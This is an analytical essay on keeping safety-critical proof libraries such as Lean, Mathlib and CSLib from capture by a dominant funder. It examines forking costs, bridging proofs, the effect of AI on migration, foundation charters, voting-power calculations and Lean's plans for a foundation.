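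Some people in the discussion were reluctant. Massot wanted to see a convincing list of benefits first, and thought that keeping de Moura happy mattered more than fixing a few definitions. Rob Lewis saw nothing that would justify the drawbacks. Carneiro himself expected that Mathlib would find it difficult or impossible to support both versions. He explained that moving even one theorem between Lean's core library and Mathlib would cause an error in one version or the other.

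The fork went ahead anyway, and its first nightly build came out in April 2019. Simon Hudon, who prepared the build, wrote that Ullrich seemed relieved that the community would handle the bugs. The last official release had been 3.4.2, and the community had reached version 3.51.1 by June 2023, according to a package listing, AUR's *lean-community* (2020). The next month, volunteers finished moving Mathlib to Lean 4, and the community returned to the official version.

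The Lean 3 fork is good evidence that users can maintain a proof assistant after its developers abandon it, but weak evidence that they could break away from a funder who controls one. Lean's developers had stopped work on Lean 3 and didn't mind the fork, so users didn't have to choose between two active versions. A controlling funder would probably keep paying engineers, publishing releases and offering certifiers an official version, and a fork's maintainers would have to compete with all of that.

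The move to Lean 4 also gives some idea of how hard it is to bring two versions back together. Developers created the new Mathlib repository in May 2021 and finished the move in July 2023. Moving to a new fork would be much easier because the fork starts out identical to the original, but it would get harder as the two diverged.

### What happened to 220 earlier forks

Robles and González-Barahona looked for every fork that the English Wikipedia mentioned in August 2011 and found 220. They then checked which projects still had active developers. These are their results for the 218 forks in their table of outcomes:

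| Outcome | Forks | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both projects continued | 95 | 44% |
| Only the fork continued | 65 | 30% |
| Only the original continued | 30 | 14% |
| Neither continued | 19 | 9% |
| The two merged again | 7 | 3% |
| Other | 2 | 1% |

The fork outlived the original about twice as often as the original outlived the fork, but this includes 44 forks that people started because the original had stopped or seemed likely to, as with Lean 3. Excluding those 44, the fork was still active in 116 of 174 cases, or 67%.

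That probably overstates a new fork's chances, because a fork that died within weeks was unlikely to be mentioned on Wikipedia. RedMonk describes an early decline as typical. The 29 forks whose founders wanted the community to have more say are the closest to a response to capture, but the study doesn't report their outcomes separately.

Few forks have merged again, so a library like Mathlib would probably stay split if it forked. Because its parts have to stay compatible, later authors would have to choose one version or do some of their work twice.

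### When it pays to leave

A group of users gains by moving to a fork if

L > U + M + R,

where L is the expected loss from staying, U is the cost of upkeep, M is the cost of migration, and R is what users lose because certifiers don't recognise the fork. Here is an example over five years, with invented figures:

| | Assumption | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upkeep (U) | Ten engineers at $200,000 a year | $10 million |
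| Migration (M) | 200 dependent projects at $20,000 each | $4 million |
| Loss of recognition (R) | 20 products that each lose $500,000 in sales | $10 million |
| Total cost of leaving | | $24 million |
| Expected loss from staying (L) | A 10% chance of losing $150 million | $15 million |

If certifiers accepted the fork from the first day, leaving would cost $14 million and users would gain $1 million. If certifiers hesitated long enough to cause the $10 million in lost sales, users would do better to stay. The threat of a fork would still limit the funder, but only loosely, because the funder could impose expected losses of almost $24 million before leaving became worthwhile.

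Users also have to leave together. The expected loss from staying is $75,000 for each of the 200 projects. Even with immediate recognition, leaving costs each project $70,000 if they all go, but $120,000 if only 100 do, because fewer projects share the upkeep. At least 182 would have to leave for each of them to gain. Every project would prefer to wait to see whether the others left first.

The comparison leaves out people who can't fork the library. Suppose its braking model overestimates how well cars brake. Car makers then get their certificates more easily, so they may lose almost nothing by staying. Pedestrians bear the risk, and they have no dependent project to move to a fork. Forking therefore works best as a check when a funder's choices hurt other developers, and works badly when those choices suit every developer but harm the public.

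A certifier could make leaving much easier by publishing, before anyone needs to fork, the conditions under which it would accept a fork's certificates. Users could also rehearse a fork by having one engineer keep a mirror, rebuild the dependent projects on separate servers every month and record what breaks. This would cost about $1 million over five years and make a threat to leave more believable. A working copy may still not be enough without recognition, as with the rival package service that followed the RubyGems dispute.

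### Bridging proofs between two libraries

Redis's users could switch to Valkey easily because other programs connect to both in the same way. Vivian Voss, a software blogger, argues that Valkey and OpenTofu succeeded because each tool had a narrow, stable, documented interface. A proof library has no narrow interface, because proofs elsewhere may rely on any of its definitions or theorems.

If a fork leaves a definition and everything it depends on unchanged, old proofs that use the definition should still check. If the fork changes the definition, a theorem about the original doesn't establish anything about the new version until somebody writes a bridging proof, which shows that the two definitions are equivalent or at least that one implies the other.

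Suppose the original library and the fork define a sorted list differently:

- *Original:* each item is no greater than the next item.
- *Fork:* each item is no greater than any later item.

Any list that fits the fork's definition also fits the original one, because the next item is a later item. Conversely, suppose a list fits the original definition, and x comes before y in it. From x to y, no item is greater than the one after it, so x is no greater than y. The two definitions are therefore equivalent, and every theorem about sorted lists in one library carries over to the other.

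The second half of that proof works only because "no greater than" is transitive: if a is no greater than b, and b is no greater than c, then a is no greater than c. Suppose a library for temperature sensors instead uses "at most one degree higher than", which isn't transitive. The readings 22, 21 and 20 fit the original definition, because each is at most one degree higher than the next. They don't fit the fork's definition, because 22 is two degrees higher than 20. No bridging proof from the original to the fork can therefore exist for this comparison.

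Sometimes a bridge proof can convert certificates from the original library to the fork, but only by weakening their claims. If the original braking model assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s² and the fork assumes 5 m/s², every stopping distance is 1.6 times as long in the fork. A single proof of this would convert any certificate for "stops within 30 m" into one for "stops within 48 m". If the law requires stopping within 30 m, the manufacturer can't use the converted certificate.

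Other definitions have no conversion factor. A proof that an AI agent never injures anyone puts no limit on how much money the agent could lose for its customers. If a fork adds financial loss to the definition of harm, the developer has to prove the financial part from scratch, and may find that it's false.

Certificates are easier to transfer from a strict definition to a lenient one than the reverse. People who fork a library to correct a slanted definition will usually make it stricter, so developers whose products pass only the lenient definition would lose their certificates by joining the fork. The worse the slant, the more such developers there are likely to be, so it may be hardest to attract developers to a fork when the public needs it most.

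A smaller, practical problem is that Lean can't import two libraries together if they define the same name, and a new fork shares almost all its names with the original. Before anyone can state that two definitions are equivalent, somebody has to rename one of them.

### How AI changes the cost of a fork

AI systems can now do much of the work of moving proofs from one library to another. In an experiment that the Lean FRO describes, the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Anthropic's model Claude to help verify part of Move, a programming language. He produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, compared with the five to six months expected without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, which are also most of the work in migration, but Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies. This was one expert's project, and the time without AI is only an estimate.

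If AI reduced the cost of migration by a similar proportion, each project in the example would pay about $5,000 instead of $20,000. Suppose it also halved the cost of upkeep:

| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upkeep | $10 million | $5 million |
| Migration | $4 million | $1 million |
| Loss of recognition | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total | $24 million | $16 million |

Leaving would still cost more than the $15 million expected loss from staying, because AI wouldn't by itself persuade certifiers to accept the fork. But if they accepted it immediately, only 72 of the 200 projects, instead of 182, would have to move together for each to gain. Cheaper proofs would therefore help smaller groups leave if somebody recognised their certificates.

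AI might also make a complete rewrite practical. The Lean FRO reports that a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, to Lean and proved that decompressing the compressed data returns the original. Users of a captured library could have an AI system build a replacement in the same way. They could choose every definition afresh, but they would still have to agree on them.

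In Tau Ceti, AI agents write the proofs and AI reviewers check every proposed change, but mathematicians choose the targets. A fork of a safety library would need people to make harder choices, such as what counts as harm, and to measure things like how fast cars can brake. AI can write a bridging proof where one exists, but it can't make two different definitions equivalent.

If easier forking led to many forks, certifiers would have many definitions of harm to audit and might stay with the official one. AI systems are also adding to the proofs that would have to be moved to a fork. If the dominant funder is an AI company, it may have better models than the people trying to leave, so the official library could improve faster than the fork.

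## Foundation charters that keep any one member from taking control

A fork is hard to sustain largely because the dominant funder keeps the official library, including its name and its standing with certifiers. A foundation's charter can stop any one funder from holding these in the first place, by fixing seats, votes, assets and how the rules can change. Each clause below blocks one or two of the five channels of control (money, paid staff, seats and votes, assets, and recognition), but a determined funder can get around each clause.

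| Clause | Channel it blocks | How a funder could get round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The foundation is a charity | Assets | Fill the charity's board with friendly people |
| The foundation holds the name, domain, repositories and release keys | Assets, recognition | Have its own staff run the servers and keep the passwords |
| No company has more than a fixed share of seats, counting affiliates together | Seats and votes | Seat a consultant, or a company that it partly owns |
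| The board that raises money doesn't decide technical questions | Money, seats and votes | Cut the budget of a team whose decisions it dislikes |
| No donor gives more than a fixed share of income | Money | Give through another nonprofit, or lend engineers instead |
| People with a conflict of interest don't vote | Seats and votes, paid staff | Rely on a colleague who thinks the same way |
| Changes to definitions or the charter need a supermajority | Seats and votes | Hold enough votes to block a correction |
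| The legal seat is in a neutral country | Assets | Leave the servers, staff and donors where they were |
| The assets go to a similar nonprofit on closure, and nobody can sell them | Assets | Hire the staff and leave the assets behind |

A charter can do least about recognition, because certifiers outside the foundation choose which release to accept. A foundation that owns the library's name can still stop a funder from calling its own version official.

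### Charity or trade association

Under American law, a foundation is commonly either a charity or a trade association. A charity, such as the Apache Software Foundation, must serve the public, and its donors can deduct their gifts. A trade association, such as the Linux Foundation or the Rust Foundation, serves the shared interests of an industry and collects dues from its members.

The difference between a charity and a trade association matters most when the organisation closes. A charity's remaining assets must go to another charitable purpose or to a government. A trade association can generally divide them among its members unless its charter forbids this, so a library's name and domain could end up with one of the companies that funded it.

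American tax law also tests how widely a charity raises its money. To count as a public charity, an organisation funded by gifts usually has to receive at least a third of its support from the public over five years. Each private donor's gifts count towards that third only up to 2% of the organisation's total support. Suppose a library receives $25 million over five years, including $15 million from one company. The limit is then $500,000 per donor. If the other $10 million comes from ten donors giving $1 million each, only $5.5 million counts as public support, or 22%, and the library fails the test. If it comes from 20 donors giving $500,000 each, $10.5 million counts, or 42%, and the library passes.

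The company gave 60% of the money in both cases. Having many other donors therefore helps a library pass the test, but the test doesn't limit how much the largest donor gives. A charity that fails this test can sometimes qualify under a looser one. Otherwise it becomes a private foundation, which must follow stricter rules but can still take the company's money.

### A promise of openness and a lock on assets

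On 3 September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and develops Transformers, one of the AI tools whose contributors Osborne and colleagues counted. Nvidia promised to keep Hugging Face open, according to The Next Web's report *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026).

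Nvidia may well keep that promise. People who download AI models need chips to run them, so an open site is good for Nvidia's main business. But the promise leaves the decision with Nvidia. A rival chip maker that has spent years making its products work with Transformers can copy the code under the open licence, but has no vote on what the official version supports next.

PyTorch has stronger protection because Meta gave it to a foundation. If another company bought Meta, it would get Meta's engineers and Meta's seat on the PyTorch Foundation's board, but not PyTorch's name. The same protection for a safety library would require a separate body to own the name, domain, repositories and keys, under a charter that prohibits selling them. The charter would also have to prohibit the closest substitutes for a sale, such as an exclusive licence to use the name or a 20-year contract for one company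 to run the build servers.

A foundation can lock up assets and still have a board with little independence, as in the case of Zulip, the chat software that hosts the Lean community's discussions. In *Announcing the Zulip Foundation*, Abbott (2026) writes that he was reluctant to take outside investment in his company, Kandra Labs, because duties to investors might eventually force it to compromise its values. In May 2026 he announced that he was donating the company to a new nonprofit, which would own it with no other stockholders and no debt. The foundation can also apply for grants that the company couldn't get.

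In the same announcement, Abbott said that he and three other senior people were leaving to join Anthropic. Three of the four directors on the foundation's first board are in that group. Abbott was looking for a fifth director, but the foundation would need three more from elsewhere before Anthropic's employees made up less than half of the board. Nothing suggests that Anthropic paid for this or wants to control a chat program, and the three directors had run Zulip for years. The announcement calls the commitment to Zulip's values permanent but mentions no limit on how many directors may share an employer.

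### Seats and fees at four foundations

The Apache Software Foundation gives votes only to people. Its individual members elect nine directors each year and choose new members themselves. Companies can sponsor it, but sponsorship doesn't buy a seat. The other three foundations in this table give companies a formal role:

| | Who decides | What a top-tier company gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apache Software Foundation | Directors elected by individual members; each project's committee decides on its code | Public thanks, but no seat |
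| Rust Foundation | Company directors and project directors, with a majority of each group needed | A director |
| PyTorch Foundation | A company board for the budget; individual maintainers for the code | A board seat |
| Agentic AI Foundation | A company board for the budget and new projects; each project's maintainers for its code | A board seat |

The Agentic AI Foundation is the newest of these foundations. The Linux Foundation launched it in December 2025 to look after shared tools for AI agents, beginning with one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block.

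Such seats can be expensive. When Microsoft joined the Linux Foundation itself as a platinum member in 2016, that level cost $500,000 a year and came with a seat on the board. A fixed price helps neutrality because a company that gave $15 million, 30 times the fee, would get no more votes than one that paid the fee. But a university group or a road safety charity probably couldn't afford a seat.

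Apache's system avoids this problem, but a company can still hire people who already have votes. Apache projects also let a single qualified contributor veto a code change by giving a technical reason. This is a sensible protection against bad code, but in a library of safety definitions it would let a company with one such employee block a correction for as long as the employee could find plausible objections.

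The Rust Foundation makes a takeover harder by dividing its board into two groups. The board began with five company directors and five project directors, and a decision needed support from at least three in each group. A company with one seat could not pass or block a motion alone. But if it also employed three of the project directors, it could block any motion, so the limit on directors who share an employer has to cover both groups.

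*The Steering Committee Elections Template* from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the Linux Foundation, recommends that no company hold more than a third of the seats on a committee of seven or more, or more than two seats on a smaller one. CSLib is not a CNCF project, but its six-member steering committee would exceed this limit by one seat because three of its members have ties to Amazon.

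The limit has to apply after the election too. Kubernetes, whose rules CNCF simplified for its template, requires members to resign if a job change or takeover puts one employer over the limit. Nvidia's purchase raises this question at the PyTorch Foundation, where Nvidia had a board seat from the start and Hugging Face joined at the same level in 2023. Linux Foundation charters usually allow only one company in a related group to appoint a board member.

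These charters usually treat companies as related when one owns more than half of the other. That threshold is too high for AI companies. The Agentic AI Foundation began with eight platinum members, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, but none owns a majority, so all five count as separate under the usual rule. A safety library could lower the threshold to 20%, the level at which accountants normally presume an investor has significant influence. It could also count part-time company posts, such as Amazon's for academics, as affiliations, which would settle how to count Barrett at CSLib.

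### What a vote is worth

Some charters give larger donors more votes, and a member's power can then be much greater than its share of the votes. Suppose five members have 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and a motion needs five of the nine. The largest member has 44% of the votes.

The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote is decisive. The other four members can split between yes and no in 16 ways, and the largest member decides the result in 14 of them. The two exceptions are when all four vote no, because the largest member's four votes are too few to pass a proposal, and when all four vote yes, because their five votes are already enough.

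Each of the four smaller members, whether it has two votes or one, is decisive in only two cases: when the largest member alone supports the motion, and when the other three smaller members alone do. That makes 14 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 22 decisive votes, of which the largest member has 14, or 64%.

Now suppose the charter limits every member to two votes, so that four of the seven are needed:

| Member | Votes | Decisive cases | Power | Votes when capped | Decisive cases | Power |
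| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest | 4 (44%) | 14 | 64% | 2 (29%) | 8 | 29% |
| Second | 2 (22%) | 2 | 9% | 2 (29%) | 8 | 29% |
| Each of the other three | 1 (11%) | 2 | 9% | 1 (14%) | 4 | 14% |
| Total | 9 | 22 | | 7 | 28 | |

The cap brings each member's power into line with its votes. Without the cap, the second member has twice as many votes as the smallest members but no more power, so it has little reason to pay for the extra votes.

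The index assumes that members vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way. Companies that sell similar products probably won't. If the two largest members in the capped version always vote together, they have four of the seven votes and can pass anything.

The index also combines the power to pass motions with the power to block them, which can be misleading for a library. Suppose the uncapped foundation requires a two-thirds majority, or six of the nine votes. The largest member's power on the index falls from 64% to 55% (12 of 22), but it gains a veto because the other members have only five votes in total. Anyone drafting a charter should therefore also check what each member could block alone.

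A limit of one-third works well with a two-thirds rule because the other members can always pass a motion if they all agree. CNCF's limit of two seats on smaller committees doesn't guarantee this. On a committee of five, a two-thirds majority takes four votes, so a company with two seats can block a motion. On a board of three, two seats are a majority. The Lean FRO had three directors in November 2025, so its successor would need either a larger board or a limit of one seat.

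SciML, a family of open-source scientific software, lets council members with a conflict of interest discuss an issue but not vote on it. A charter with such a rule also has to specify whether a majority means a majority of all members or only of those who can vote. If CSLib needed four votes out of six and its three members with Amazon ties recused themselves, no motion could pass, just as if they had voted no.

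### Supermajorities for definitions

Requiring a two-thirds vote to change a definition stops a narrow majority from weakening it. But it also makes a definition that was too weak from the start harder to strengthen, so a funder whose engineers wrote the first version of the library might welcome the rule.

A library of machine-checked proofs can make its safety standard easier to tighten than to loosen. A simple majority could approve a new definition of "safe" if the proposer proves that every system that meets it also meets the old one, since the change could then only make the standard stricter. Any other change would need two-thirds. For example, a simple majority could add financial loss to the definition of harm, but removing it would take two-thirds. The kernel would confirm which rule applied, so nobody would have to argue about the proposer's motives.

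This rule has two weaknesses. A company could propose a stricter definition that its own design meets but a rival's equally safe design doesn't. It could also leave the old definition alone, add a weaker one under a new name, and persuade certifiers to use that. Preventing the first requires reviewers who have no product to certify. To prevent the second, the charter could apply the two-thirds rule to the library's list of recommended definitions for certificates.

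The charter needs similar protection, or a majority could vote away the limit on seats. Linux Foundation charters commonly require approval from both two-thirds of the board and the Linux Foundation to amend them. Requiring outside approval helps because a company can't change the charter just by winning over the board, though it also gives the Linux Foundation a veto. CNCF recommends allowing at least a week for comments on proposed changes, which seems too short for a library whose users may include regulators.

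### Keeping money away from technical decisions

At the PyTorch and Agentic AI foundations, the companies on the board approve budgets but leave the code to maintainers. This separation can fail if one company employs most of the maintainers. The blog post *react just left meta* raises this problem with React, a website-building tool that Meta handed to a foundation. Meta still employed most of React's core team, and the foundation's new executive director had also come from Meta. The post also recalls an earlier foundation in which Microsoft continued to drive almost all technical decisions. Board members resigned, and critics called it a foundation in name only. The post is from a personal blog and is critical in tone, but it reasonably argues that a foundation has to demonstrate its independence over years.

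SciML, by contrast, gives both jobs to its contributors. Its steering council approves spending as well as code, and people qualify for the council by doing at least a year of substantial work on the project, so no donor can buy a seat. But the council chooses its own new members and appoints the committee that reviews its actions, so outsiders would have trouble correcting it if one company came to employ most of its members.

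Another option is to pool the donors' money and have someone else award it. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026) describes a $15 million programme for mathematics that the three organisations announced in October. Anthropic and OpenAI each committed $5 million. If the Simons Foundation is the only other contributor, it committed the remaining $5 million. The Simons Foundation will manage and award the funding, partly through an open call for proposals.

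Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can decide alone who gets a grant, but both still have some influence. Anthropic's $5 million includes computing and access to its Claude models, so researchers may build their work around its products. OpenAI wants its contribution to help mathematicians examine AI-produced results, including OpenAI's own. That could lead to useful criticism of OpenAI's work, but it also steers attention towards that work.

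A direct limit on each donor's share of gifts can cost a library a lot of money. The Lean FRO's known gifts before Amazon's come to $10.3 million. If no donor could provide more than a third of all gifts, Amazon could have given at most $5.15 million alongside them. If Amazon had offered $15 million, the Lean FRO would have had to turn down almost $10 million or raise another $19.7 million from other donors.

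A better rule would limit how much of each year's *spending* could come from one donor and put the rest of that donor's gift in a reserve. If the limit were $1.5 million a year, a gift of $15 million would last ten years. The donor couldn't threaten to stop paying next year, because the foundation would already have the money. Some donors would refuse because they want results sooner.

### Plans for a Lean foundation

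The Lean FRO has aimed to become a foundation from the start. Its first roadmap, for August 2023 to July 2024, set the goal of a foundation similar to those behind Rust and Linux, and its second roadmap repeated the goal. The Simons Foundation says more definitely that the Lean FRO will disband after five years and become a nonprofit foundation. Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* dates the five-year mission from July 2023, so it should end around July 2028.

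Little else about the foundation is public. The Lean FRO's plan for September 2026 to February 2027 covers compilers, proof automation and independent checking but doesn't mention a foundation. Asked about Lean's future in The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean*, an interview recorded after Amazon's gift, de Moura talked about software verification and didn't mention a successor to the nonprofit. No charter, member list or fee schedule appears to have been published. It is also unclear who will own Lean's name, website and GitHub account, and whether the foundation will include CSLib, whose code is in the same account.

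The Rust and Linux foundations are both trade associations, but Convergent Research, which currently houses the Lean FRO, is a charity and can't simply give its assets to an association of companies. For a library that safety certificates depend on, a charity would be the safer choice, since its assets would have to stay in public use if it closed. A charity could still copy the Rust Foundation's two groups of directors.

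Separating the board from technical decisions will be harder for Lean than for Mathlib. In its second roadmap, the Lean FRO welcomed outside contributors but encouraged newcomers to start with less critical parts and earn the core team's trust before working on the rest. That is sensible engineering, but as a result most people who understand Lean's core probably work for the Lean FRO. If the new foundation inherits them, its technical committee will consist largely of its own employees, and whoever controls the budget will control their jobs. Reserving some committee seats for Mathlib's maintainers and certifiers would help, and the foundation could start training outside reviewers well before 2028.

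The largest recent gifts are also meant for specific purposes. According to *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026), Gerko's $5 million gift to the Lean FRO pays for a team of five engineers to improve the user interface over three years. If those years are counted from the announcement in July 2025, the project would end just as the Lean FRO does. De Moura told The Peterman Post that Amazon's donation is meant to speed up Lean's development as a system for verifying software and hardware. Both purposes are worthwhile, and safety certificates need software verification. But a charter could require that a fixed share of every such gift, perhaps a fifth, go to work that no donor has chosen, such as maintaining the kernel. A fifth of Gerko's gift would have been $1 million.

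Lean's funding may also change before the foundation exists. In September 2026 XTX Markets, Gerko's firm, announced additional support for the Lean FRO, which lists the support but not the amount. In its own announcement, Amazon calls its support long-term but doesn't say whether it would continue that support under a new foundation or expect a seat. Both questions will be easier to settle before the foundation depends on Amazon's support.

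In his talk *The State of Lean*, de Moura summarises his approach to proofs as "Don't trust us. Verify." Users can do this by running another checker. The advice is less useful for governance, because users can't verify in the same way that a board will treat them fairly next year. De Moura also promised in the talk that 2026 would be the last year of major changes to the language and its standard library. That promise would help anyone who maintains certificates, but like Nvidia's, it depends on the people who made it. A charter could make it a rule, for example by requiring a year's notice before any change that breaks existing proofs.

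### Departing funders and hired maintainers

A charter can prepare a library for losing its main funder, but it can't replace the money. Suppose a foundation spends $4 million a year and gets 60% of it, or $2.4 million, from one company. If its charter requires a reserve equal to a year's spending, the foundation could cover the gap for 20 months after the company leaves. It would then have to find other donors or dismiss about 12 of its 20 engineers. The company could cause this without breaking any rule, and everyone else would know that even if the company's directors never mentioned it in a meeting.

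A charter also cannot stop a funder from hiring the maintainers, because no clause could reasonably forbid them to leave. When Zulip's four leaders left for Anthropic, 12 staff stayed, and Abbott expected development to slow for about three months. He said he joined because of Anthropic's commitment to responsible AI.

A limit on how many maintainers can share an employer can make this problem worse. Suppose Mathlib allowed no company to employ more than a third of its maintainers, and an AI company hired 14 of the 28. Seven of those 14 would have to give up their roles, leaving the company with seven of the remaining 21, exactly a third. Mathlib would lose seven experienced reviewers when review is already its bottleneck, and the company would still employ all 14.
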